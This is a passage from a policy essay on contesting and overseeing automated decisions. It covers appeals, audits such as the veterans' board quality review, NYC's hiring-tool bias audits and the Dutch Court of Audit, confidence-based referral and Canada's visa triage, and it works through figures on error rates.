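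The applicant also needs reasons specific enough to answer. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) gives the example of a person told "your risk score was 0.73", who has an explanation but can't verify the score or test what would have changed it. From an analysis of 168 legal cases, Stewart concludes that challengers need access to the evidence and then a legal rule that makes the fault count. The benefits applicant could meet the first requirement if the letter named the employer, the wages and the database. A risk score is harder to dispute because no single document refutes it, so the defendant may need to see how the score changes when the inputs do.

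The burden of proof also matters. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* reports the view that the operator should have to show that the decision was fair, rather than the applicant having to show that it was unfair. Under that rule, the applicant should win if the agency can't show that its employment record is current.

The reviewer should have the authority to reverse the decision, have no stake in defending it, and accept new evidence. New evidence makes an appeal different from most experiments on human review, where participants had little information beyond what the AI had. A reviewer who only rereads the database entry is likely to repeat the software's mistake, but a dismissal letter would give them a reason to disagree with it.

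An appeal can succeed and still come too late. The law can reduce this harm by pausing the decision while the appeal is open. Bellovin, in *Contestability*, cites *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 case in which the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give a person a full hearing before stopping their welfare payments. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder can withhold the disputed amount until the company has investigated. But a pause doesn't help a new applicant, who has no payments to continue. To help one, the agency would have to pay a provisional benefit and risk not getting it back. A successful appeal is also useless if a platform removes a post about tomorrow's demonstration and restores it next week. Schwemer and Koivisto doubt in their Verfassungsblog essay that later review can repair the harm of automated removals.

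Finally, the agency must learn from the appeals it loses. If ten applicants win because the agency relied on the same outdated database, it should find everyone else it refused because of that database and reopen their claims. Otherwise it can pay the few who complain without fixing the fault. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed welfare debts based on averaged income, continued for years after tribunals began ruling against individual debts.

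### When appeals reduce errors

Suppose software refuses 10,000 claims, and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals that reach them and 10% of the correct ones. If 5% of each group appeals, reviewers receive 50 wrong refusals and 450 correct ones. They fix 40 errors and create 45, so the appeals add five wrong decisions overall. If 20% of wrongly refused claimants appeal and the rate for the others stays at 5%, reviewers fix 160 errors and still create 45.

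| Who appeals | Appeals | Errors fixed | Errors created | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of everyone | 500 | 40 | 45 | 960 |
| 20% of the wrongly refused, 5% of the rest | 650 | 160 | 45 | 840 |
| 5% of the wrongly refused, 20% of the rest | 1,850 | 40 | 180 | 960 |
| Everyone (the same as routine review of refusals) | 10,000 | 800 | 900 | 200 |

Call the share of wrongly refused people who appeal *w*, and the share of rightly refused people who appeal *r*. With *c* and *f* as the reviewers' catch rate and false override rate, appeals reduce the number of errors if:

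(w/r) × (c/f) > right refusals / wrong refusals

This is the break-even condition for routine review with one extra term, w/r, which measures how well people select themselves. In the example, the right side is 9 and c/f is 8, so the wrongly refused need only be more than 1.125 times as likely to appeal as everyone else. Appeals can therefore reduce errors even with reviewers who would add errors if they read every refusal. Appeals also take less time. At an hour each, 650 appeals take 650 hours, while reading all 10,000 refusals for 15 minutes each takes 2,500. But even in the second row, 840 people who should have received the benefit still don't.

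Only refused applicants appeal, so appeals can fix only wrongful refusals and the only new errors they can create are wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as a wrongful payment, the appeals in the first row prevent 80 units of harm and cause 45. Huq warns against treating the harm appeals cause as zero. Money paid to someone who isn't entitled to it could have gone to someone in need, and a bail appeal that wrongly frees a defendant may lead to a violent crime.

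Huq's main worry is that wealth, class and knowledge of the system are likely to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case are. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* applies the argument to the exam grades that algorithms estimated in 2020. If the parents who appealed were mostly wealthy, and their children had deserved their low grades, reviewers might raise many of those grades by mistake. Nobody would appeal against a grade that was too high, so any inflated grades at wealthy schools would remain.

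However, a gap between how often rich and poor people appeal doesn't increase errors by itself. Suppose the software is wrong equally often about both groups and reviewers treat them alike. If the rich appeal twice as often, they get twice as many corrections, which is unfair, but the ratio of errors fixed to errors created is the same as if both groups appealed equally often.

That ratio gets worse if the software's mistakes fall mainly on people who rarely appeal. Suppose half of the 10,000 refused applicants are better off, and the software has wrongly refused 200 of them and 800 of the poorer half. If 10% of the better-off applicants and 5% of the poorer ones appeal, reviewers fix 48 errors and create 69. They correct 8% of the wrongful refusals in the better-off group and 4% in the poorer one. The ratio also gets worse if better-off people are more skilled at persuading reviewers to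 reverse correct refusals, as in the exam example.

Huq considers limiting appeals to people whose scores fall just beyond the threshold for refusal, where the software's predictions are least certain. This would save time, but it is better suited to correcting uncertain predictions than factual errors. A background check that confuses an applicant with someone who has a criminal record may put the applicant's score far beyond the threshold, leaving them unable to appeal.

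Huq doubts that reviewers can tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. Whether they can depends on the evidence. A reviewer can call the employer to confirm a dismissal letter, but has no similar way to check an applicant's account of a bad back.

### How often people appeal and win

American health insurers receive very few appeals. In 2024, insurers on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied about 85 million claims for care from providers in their networks. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, counts at least 262,982 appeals, about 0.3% of those denials. KFF reports that the insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its raw counts give 63%. Patients then took at least 5,881 cases to an external reviewer.

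These figures cover all denials, by software or staff, and many gave the patient little reason to appeal. A clinic may have sent the same bill twice, or replaced a faulty claim with a new one that the insurer paid. A 2023 KFF survey is a better guide to how people behave when something has gone wrong. One in ten insured adults who had an insurance problem in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Only 40% believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure.

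Insurers reverse more of their decisions when patients appeal before treatment. A later KFF analysis found that marketplace insurers denied 18% of standard requests for advance approval in 2025 and overturned an average of 43% of the denials that people appealed (employercoverage, 2026, *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans*).

Complaints to online platforms are far more numerous. The European Commission says that users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, found that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome that they reported for the second half of 2025. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did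 not disclose the results. The reversal rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, where many of the complaints probably came from sellers whose products SHEIN had taken down.

With so many complaints, it is hard to believe that a person examines each one closely. The 45.3 million complaints average about 246,000 a day, which at two minutes each would occupy more than 1,900 reviewers working 30 productive hours a week. Companies of this size could afford that, but two minutes leaves little time to consider new evidence. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions, and a platform might try to comply by having a few people watch software that sorts most of the complaints. Applying the rule against solely automated handling would then require deciding whether their involvement is more than token, as under Article 22 of the GDPR.

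Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* describes one such body, Appeals Centre Europe. The Commission says that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. In Maynard's figures for the second half, 85.5% of 7,770 decisions went against the platform. Maynard notes that people with strong cases may be more likely to persist, or that platforms may review their own decisions too leniently. Users filed only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints. Courthouse News reports that the outside decisions don't bind the platforms.

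An easy complaint route also attracts bad complaints. Maynard counts about 1.65 million suspensions in six months for "manifestly unfounded complaints", nearly all of them at YouTube. Suspensions improve the appeal system only if they discourage people with weak cases more than people with good ones. They may make it worse if mainly honest users worry about losing their accounts.

### Reversal rates and error rates

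The reversal rate on appeal doesn't measure how often a platform is wrong overall, because people are more likely to challenge a decision they think is wrong. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reports that users challenged 16 million decisions by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024 and won 35% of the time. It concludes that the platforms got more than a third of their moderation decisions wrong, but the 35% applies only to the decisions that users challenged.

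In the benefits calculation, reviewers reverse 17% of appeals if everyone refused is equally likely to appeal, and 32% if people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal. In both cases, the software wrongly refuses the same 1,000 people, or 10% of those it refuses.

The number of wrong insurance denials is even more uncertain. Insurers reversed roughly 97,000 denials on appeal, about 0.1% of all denials. If unappealed denials were wrong at the same rate that appealed ones were reversed, around 30 million would be wrong. If nearly everyone with a good case appealed, the number would be closer to 100,000. The appeals data are consistent with both estimates. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, because the patient may have supplied a missing document, or the insurer may have given in to avoid a dispute.

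An agency has to examine the cases of people who don't appeal to learn about them. It could have reviewers investigate a random sample of unappealed refusals as thoroughly as they would an appeal. It could also offer a random group of refused applicants help with appealing and see how many of the extra appeals succeed. The reasons for reversals, unlike the reversal rate, show the agency which faults to look for in the other files.

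### Who stays silent

Huq predicts that well-off people will appeal more, but this can't be tested with the insurance data. Insurers report how many denials their customers appealed, but not the customers' income, language or disability. In KFF's survey, however, people on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, were more likely to know about external appeals than people with marketplace plans (45% against 34%). Among people on Medicare, which mainly covers those over 65, the figure was 58%. People who know about appeals may still not make one.

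Levesque (2024) calls elites' better access to human judgment "analog privilege." In content moderation, Levesque argues, most users get automated guesses made in bulk, while a select few get human review. If so, giving everyone a formal right to human review may matter less than the informal access that some users have.

Disability and language barriers can make it harder to appeal, even when everyone has the same right to do so. Someone whose illness makes paperwork difficult must do more of it to contest a denied disability benefit. Agencies can also misread silence, as California's unemployment agency did when it took unanswered identity requests as signs of fraud. An agency that treats silence as agreement can misjudge people who couldn't read its letter.

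More notice and help will not necessarily reduce errors. If a campaign persuades 20% of all refused applicants to appeal, the reviewers in the example fix 160 errors and create 180. The help has to raise w more than r. Giving more specific reasons for refusal is a promising way to do this. Suppose the refusal letter says, "Our records show that you still work at Hill's Bakery." An applicant who lost that job sees the mistake at once, and one who still works there sees little to dispute. A vague letter about "information we hold" helps neither of them. An agency could test this by sending the specific letter to a random half of refused applicants and comparing who appeals and who wins.

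For some errors, the agency could start the appeal itself. Software could compare the documents in each refused claim with the database and send the file to a reviewer whenever the two conflict. The applicant who attached a dismissal letter would then get a review without asking for one. When people have to request an appeal themselves, few may do so, as the low petition rate for clearing criminal records suggests.

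### The burden on people already harmed

Green objects that appeals put the burden of correcting errors on the people those errors have hurt. The benefits applicant has to work out what went wrong, find the dismissal letter and argue with the agency, perhaps while behind on the rent. If the applicant gives up, the agency saves money. An agency that relies on appeals may therefore have little reason to improve its first decisions or make appeals easier.

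The measures already described would shift some of this burden. A pause or provisional payment gives the applicant something to live on, and if the agency bears the burden of proof, the applicant doesn't have to explain how the database works. A legislature could also make the agency pay a fixed sum for every refusal it has to reverse. But the agency would still save money when people it wrongly refused never complain, unless it also had to look for them.

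Groups can also take on part of the work of contesting decisions. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for versions of a group right to contest AI systems. A legal aid office that sees 40 clients with the same false employment record could then challenge the database once, on behalf of everyone in it. Similarly, Courthouse News reports that civil society organisations, including the Slovak group digiQ, have used the Digital Services Act to send an outside dispute body large batches of complaints about racist and antisemitic posts that platforms left online. Group challenges like these depend on someone funding the organisations, and on the organisations noticing a pattern among people who may never have met.

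Huq would rather enforce the quality of the whole system through mandatory audits or an ombudsman. This would avoid both Green's objection and the gap between rich and poor, because nobody would have to complain. But an audit of a random sample can miss a rare fault, such as one that affects only people who have worked abroad. A few complaints from those people could show the auditor where to look.

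## Audits and sampled review of whole systems

An official who hears an appeal can see that a refusal was wrong, but not how often the agency makes mistakes. An auditor who examines many decisions together can estimate the error rate, compare it between groups and see whether it is changing. Suppose the benefits software wrongly decides 5% of claims from people who have always worked in the country and 8% of claims from people who have also worked abroad. An official reviewing one claim at a time could not detect that difference.

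Repeated audits can also catch what Kasneci and Kasneci warn of, a system that is safe in static tests but unsafe over time.

### Who does the auditing

An agency can audit itself. Its quality-control staff know the rules and can open every file, but their managers usually want a good result to report. A company can pay an outside firm, which is less involved with the system but depends on its client for data and for next year's contract. A public body, such as a national audit office, doesn't need the business and can often demand records an agency would rather withhold. But it can usually examine only a few systems a year and may have to rely on ministers to act on its findings.

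Auditors' powers matter because some audits need more than a list of decisions. In an essay in Psyche, Huq proposes that an auditor or ombudsman make designers justify their choices in light of the best available technology. A vendor that keeps its method secret is unlikely to justify its choices to an auditor it can dismiss.

### Deciding a sample again

In blind sampled review, people decide a random sample of past cases without seeing the system's answers, and the agency then compares their decisions with the system's. Hiding the answers prevents automation bias from making the system look better than it is.

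Suppose the reviewers examine 400 claims and find that the software decided 20 of them wrongly, or 5%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021

So the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%. That is precise enough to tell a good system from a terrible one, but not to compare two groups of claimants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs this many cases in each group:

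n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 5% and 8%, n is roughly 1,050. The table shows how the work grows if each case takes 15 minutes.

| What the agency wants to learn | Cases to decide again | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate near 5%, to within 2 points | about 400 | 100 |
| An error rate near 5%, to within 1 point | about 1,800 | 450 |
| Whether two groups differ, at 5% and 8% | about 2,100 | 525 |
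| Whether two groups differ, at 5% and 6% | about 16,300 | 4,075 |

Routine review of the agency's 10,000 weekly claims takes 2,500 hours, so even the third audit takes only about as long as one day of routine review. But the agency has to choose a sample that suits the comparison. If only one claimant in 20 has worked abroad, a simple random sample would need about 21,000 claims to include 1,050 from that group. Sampling the two groups separately requires far fewer claims.

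Drift is also hard to detect in small samples. If the error rate rose from 5% to 8% between one month and the next, comparing 400 cases from each month would miss the change more often than not. Comparing 1,200 cases from each of two quarters would usually catch it, but by then the software would have been making the extra mistakes for months.

These figures all assume that the reviewers are right. If they instead got 10% of claims wrong, independently of the software's 5%, the two would disagree about 56 of 400 cases, and the reviewer would be wrong in 38 of those. An agency that counted every disagreement as a software error would report an error rate of 14%. It can avoid this by giving the 56 disputed files to a third person, who shouldn't know which answer came from the software. This still misses about two cases in which the software and the reviewer made the same mistake.

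A third person can settle whether a claimant had a job, but not how much risk justifies detaining a defendant. If a second judge decided bail without seeing the first judge's decision, comparing the two would therefore measure how much judges differ rather than how often the first one was wrong.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on sampled review comes from an American agency where people made the decisions. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who dispute decisions about their benefits, mostly for disability. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for "quality review". A team of staff attorneys looked for legal errors and wrote to the judge about any they found, so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

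Because cases were selected for review at random, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, could compare reviewed cases with unreviewed ones, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the court above the Board or how often that court rejected the Board's decision. The estimates were precise, so a small sample can't explain the result.

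The Board told Congress and the public that its decisions were 91–95% accurate, meaning the review team had found errors in only 5–9% of the drafts it read. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the team had passed as error-free.

Those figures aren't directly comparable, since the second covers only appealed cases. The court also often sends a case back because the Board explained its decision badly, which doesn't prove the veteran should have won. But inadequate explanations were among the errors that quality review was supposed to reduce.

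Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the Board arrived at its numbers. Out of respect for the judges' discretion, reviewers count only errors that the Board considers "undebatable". In 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals procedure, or 8.1%. The sample was large enough, with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, but the definition of an error was narrow. The reviewers also read the judge's draft instead of deciding the case blind. They asked whether the draft was clearly wrong, which is a much easier test to pass than whether they would have decided the case the same way.

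Finding an error didn't guarantee a correction either. Judges can ignore the reviewers' memo, and the Board doesn't check whether they fix the draft. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original data for two of the four years that Curda's office examined.

Ho and colleagues argue that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because a team that found more errors would have lowered the Board's reported accuracy rate. A companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, says the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames, a co-author who once ran the review office, told SIEPR that talented attorneys had produced "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems."

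The comparison can't rule out that the risk of review made all the judges more careful, because reviewed and unreviewed cases would then have improved together. A large improvement of this kind is unlikely, though, because from 2019 to 2022 the court still sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases veterans appealed.

An audit could also improve software more than it improved the work of the Board's 90 or so judges. A memo to one judge fixes at most one draft, while correcting a fault in a program fixes every later decision the fault would have affected. That advantage depends on someone having the authority to change the program and a reason to look for its faults.

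### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, relies on outside auditors to review software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. Vilda Vera Mayuga, head of the department that enforces the law, told the City Council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* (2025) that an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit.

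The audit mainly compares how often the tool favours different groups. If it advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24/30, or 0.8. The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, and doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, so a program that picked applicants at random would do very well on it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from only 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the city's rules apply only if the score is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters' judgment takes the tool outside the law, and outsiders can't tell whether that is true. Adding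 a person can thus remove the duty to audit, a problem much like the one with the word "solely" in the GDPR.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. It also reports that the city had received only two complaints in two years, and that staff correctly directed three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline.

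The city received only two complaints, which is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Because the city relied on complaints to enforce its audit law, the law had the same weakness as appeals on request. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The Comptroller has also examined the city's own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes criticism that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they have. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Self-reporting is a problem for later audits because auditors can't sample decisions from systems they don't know about.

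### The Netherlands Court of Audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, can examine systems that agencies might prefer to leave unexamined. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), it reported that three of the nine had passed, including one that judges whether people are medically fit to drive. Among the failures, the office responsible for identity data couldn't verify for itself that an algorithm assessed passport photos correctly, and the police didn't check a crime-forecasting system for bias. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

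*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the court picked the nine partly because they were risky, so the two-thirds failure rate does not apply to government algorithms in general. The court mainly checked whether agencies managed their algorithms properly and did not re-decide a sample of claims, so the figure also does not measure how often decisions were wrong. An agency could pass while wrongly refusing many people, or fail because of poor password controls while making good decisions.

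The court's next survey suggests that many agencies couldn't have supplied an error rate. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had used. For 35% of the systems in use, they didn't know whether the system was performing as expected. They had entered only 5% of the 433 in the public register. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, pointed out in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that organisations assess their own risks and have an incentive to call a system low-risk.

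In May 2026 the court (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch) found the same lack of results at the customs service, which uses simple risk profiles to choose which shipments of weapons and other strategic goods to inspect. According to its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026), several of the profiles auditors examined had each flagged at most one shipment in 2024. Another was set up wrongly, and the mistake caused all but one of its hits. When customs evaluated its profiles, it counted hits and inspections but mostly ignored what the inspectors had found. It would need those findings to learn how often a hit is justified, and it would have to inspect a random sample of unflagged shipments to learn what the profiles miss.

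The police did better with iTrechter, a system that searches data from sources such as number-plate cameras for signs of crime. The court tested it for 48 risks and reported in its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* that the police controlled most of them at least partly. A prosecutor approves each profile, and officers choose which hits to follow up. But the police don't record what the hits lead to, so nobody can calculate how often the system's hits or the officers' choices are right. In answers to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the court added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. About half of the profiles it examined also lacked an explicit explanation of why the personal data were necessary.

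These audits gave the public information that no appeal would have produced. Their effect on the systems is less certain. After the 2022 audit, the minister responsible for digital government promised to deal with the shortcomings, but the court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. Switching off a faulty system can also cause problems. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

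### Repairing the errors

A benefits system that decides 10,000 claims a week with a 5% error rate makes 26,000 mistakes a year. An audit of 400 claims would find about 20 mistakes. If most came from one outdated database, the agency could reopen every claim that relied on it. If the mistakes had no common cause, the agency would know that thousands of people had received the wrong decision without knowing who they were.

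The Dutch disability benefit WIA shows how large an operation to correct past errors can be, although people rather than AI made the central medical assessments. *Fouten bij WIA-uitkeringen* (2026), by the Algemene Rekenkamer (Netherlands Court of Audit), describes an operation to re-examine 51,000 files, about 13% of the new benefits awarded from 2020 to 2024. The operation covers only errors in calculating people's former daily wage. Estimates suggest that more than 16,385 people received too little and more than 12,000 too much, with an average back payment of €2,745 before tax. The Court of Audit considered it unworkable to correct the other errors or to redo assessments that nobody could now check.

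The court's earlier report on the same errors lists the benefits agency's cuts to quality checks during the pandemic among the causes. The court also found that a high official score for lawful payments had wrongly reassured both the agency and the minister. The score gave officials a reason not to look further into WIA, as the published accuracy rate did at the veterans' board and as a nominal reviewer can do for an automated system.

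A legislature that replaces routine review with audits could guard against this by deciding in advance what happens after a bad result. It could set an error rate above which the agency must suspend automatic refusals, and require the agency to reopen past cases that share the fault. It would also have to make the agency keep the documents and software version behind each decision, because auditors and appeal officials cannot re-decide a case from a file that records only the outcome.

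## Oversight built into the design of the system

If a benefits agency found in an audit that its software often refused valid claims but rarely approved invalid ones, it could let the software approve claims alone and have staff decide the rest. That would change the system's design, which also includes what staff see on their screens, how long they have for each case and what happens when the software breaks down. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to set rules for all of this instead of only requiring that a person be present.

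### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people did better than machines in air traffic control, such as improvising, and what machines did better, such as routine, repetitive tasks. This division later got the nickname "MABA-MABA", short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues use "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of adding a person to supply what a machine lacks and assuming that the pair will have the strengths of both.

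Lists of what people and machines each do better are partly right. A driver who has never seen a kangaroo will still steer around one at night, while an algorithm can fail in a situation only slightly different from those its developers prepared it for. But people and machines perform differently once they work together. A case handler who mostly watches software decide claims gets less practice at deciding them, so they are less able to take over when the software fails. The software's speed can also leave the handler too little time for the flexible judgment they were supposed to add.

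Sometimes the person overseeing a system lacks the information to help. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, an instrument wrongly indicated that an open valve was closed, and no sensor measured how much water covered the reactor. An extra operator in the control room would have seen the same false reading.

Distrusting the machine can cause accidents too. The captain of the warship USS John McCain had learned not to trust its faulty navigation system and often ran it in a backup manual mode. This switched off safeguards that could have prevented the ship's collision.

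### Lessons from railways, reactors and medical devices

Crootof and colleagues take their positive examples from three American regulators that set rules for people and machines together. The Federal Railroad Administration's rules are the most detailed. Designers of systems that stop a train automatically must ensure that the systems warn the operator in good time, show what the automation has done and why, and keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. Displays may use no more than seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happens in service.

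The last of these rules would work equally well in an office. A benefits agency that expects handlers to catch 60% of wrongful refusals by spending 15 minutes on each case would have to record that expectation and then test it.

Nuclear regulators adopted a broader requirement after Three Mile Island. Some applicants for permission to build a reactor must submit a control room design that reflects the latest research on how people use equipment. The rule is short, but the regulator's guidelines for reviewing these designs run to 563 pages. The Food and Drug Administration requires makers of some medical devices to show that the intended users can operate them effectively. It leaves more of the design to the maker, probably because a device may be used in a dim room or a moving vehicle, whereas control rooms are similar to one another.

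A well-designed interface won't help people oversee an algorithm if their employer or government punishes them for disagreeing with it. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company that makes the algorithm says its score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes despite a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so many will probably follow the score even when they think it is wrong.

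These sectors are easier to regulate than most decisions mandates cover. A train crash is clearly a failure and hard to miss, but people disagree about which prison sentences are wrong, and someone whose claim is wrongly refused may never complain. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may cost too much where lives are not at risk. They also doubt that anyone can verify whether a reviewer is protecting something as vague as fundamental rights.

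They criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for dividing duties between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it, and leaving nobody responsible for the whole. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the organisation using the system to assign competent, trained staff to oversee it, but it still divides the duties.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, proposes that courts find an organisation negligent if it puts a person in the loop of a high-risk system without designing the work around human abilities. Among other measures, Htin suggests having judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. But physicians in the heart-sound trial who answered before seeing the AI's opinion did no better overall, so design measures need testing as much as reviewers do.

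### Sending uncertain cases to a person

An agency that stops reviewing every case has to decide which outcomes the software may issue alone and which cases always go to staff. It also needs a default for uncertain cases. The benefits agency could send them to a handler, ask the applicant for another document or pay a provisional benefit in the meantime. If it sends them to a handler and nobody opens the file for two months, the applicant has in practice been refused.

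Many designs use confidence-based referral. For each claim, the software produces a decision and a score for how likely that decision is to be right. The agency uses old claims to check that the scores are well calibrated, then chooses a threshold. The software issues decisions that score above the threshold, and staff decide the remaining claims.

Suppose the software decides 10,000 claims a week and gets 500 wrong. If reviewers check every decision, fix 40% of the errors and wrongly change 3% of the correct decisions, they remove 200 errors and add 285, which raises the total to 585.

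| Software's confidence | Claims | Wrong before review | Errors reviewers would fix | Errors reviewers would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 70 | 28 | 208 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 160 | 64 | 55 |
| Low | 1,000 | 270 | 108 | 22 |

If staff review every claim, 585 end up wrong, and the work takes 2,500 hours at 15 minutes per claim. If they review only the low-confidence claims, 414 end up wrong, and the work takes 250 hours. Reviewing the medium-confidence claims as well takes another 500 hours and prevents about nine more errors, leaving 405.

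The calculation assumes that reviewers do equally well in every group, but claims that are hard for software may be hard for people too. If reviewers wrongly changed 15% of the correct decisions in the low-confidence group, they would add slightly more errors than they fixed.

Reviewers may also prefer this kind of work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as making sure borderline tests were graded fairly. The workshops were small and did not measure whether the oversight made the grades more accurate.

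Confidence-based referral fails when the software is confidently wrong. Suppose the employment database is out of date, and 300 of the 7,000 high-confidence decisions are wrongful refusals as a result. Each of these claimants is recorded as having a job they no longer have, and the rules clearly exclude people with jobs. The confidence score is still high because it measures how well the recorded facts support the decision, not whether those facts are current. None of the 300 claims goes to a handler, so the referral queue shows no sign of the problem.

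Htin wants systems to display a warning when a case lies outside the range of their training data. This could help a claimant who has worked abroad, but not one whose job record is outdated, because that record looks ordinary. The agency therefore needs some referrals that don't depend on the score. It could refer claims whose documents contradict the database, plus a random 2% of the high-confidence decisions. The random sample would contain 140 claims, take 35 hours to review, and include on average six of the 300 wrongful refusals.

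### Automating approvals only

One-sided automation lets software approve people but leaves every refusal to staff, so any wrong decision the software makes is an approval. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used a version of this for visitor visas since 2018. It started with online applications from China and India and extended the system to all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026).

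According to *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021), the original system first used rules written by experienced officers to pick out complicated applications, such as those with signs of a criminal record, and send them to an officer. A model then sorted the rest into three tiers. The software approved applicants' eligibility in the simplest tier, which included returning visitors with a good travel history, and officers decided eligibility in the other two. An officer also checked every applicant for security and criminal concerns and made the final decision, so the software automated only part of the approval. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that the department automates all the steps of an approval for some other kinds of application.

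The model's rules come from past decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, Meurrens Law's summary of released government records, explains that software tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics to find those that consistently went with approval or refusal. Each rule has a "confidence threshold" that reflects how reliably it predicts the outcome. The triage is therefore a form of confidence-based referral in which only an approval can skip the officer's eligibility check.

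IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says the system can assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster. An officer still has to do the other checks, so applicants' waiting time doesn't necessarily fall by 87%.

The department also tests the software's approvals by having officers decide 10% of the simplest applications each day without knowing that the software has approved them. Nalbandian reports that the officers agreed with the software 99% of the time up to February 2020. This check is well designed, but it measures only how often the software agrees with officers, who may themselves be wrong.

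For the other 90%, the department tells officers not to reconsider eligibility unless they come across new information. Nalbandian worries that this makes them complacent. But reconsidering every approval would return the department to uniform review, and officers who knew the software's answer would probably be less likely to find its errors than those in the blind check. Another, unusual safeguard protects junior staff from blame, because a Director General approved the officers' rules and is the official decision-maker for every automated eligibility approval.

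### People the software does not fast-track

Applicants whom the software doesn't approve may be no worse off than before. Suppose officers have 10,000 minutes for 1,000 applications, or ten minutes each. If the software approves the eligibility of 600 applicants and their remaining checks take four minutes each, officers have 7,600 minutes left for the other 400, or 19 minutes each. Those applicants get a more careful decision only if the department spends the saved time on them.

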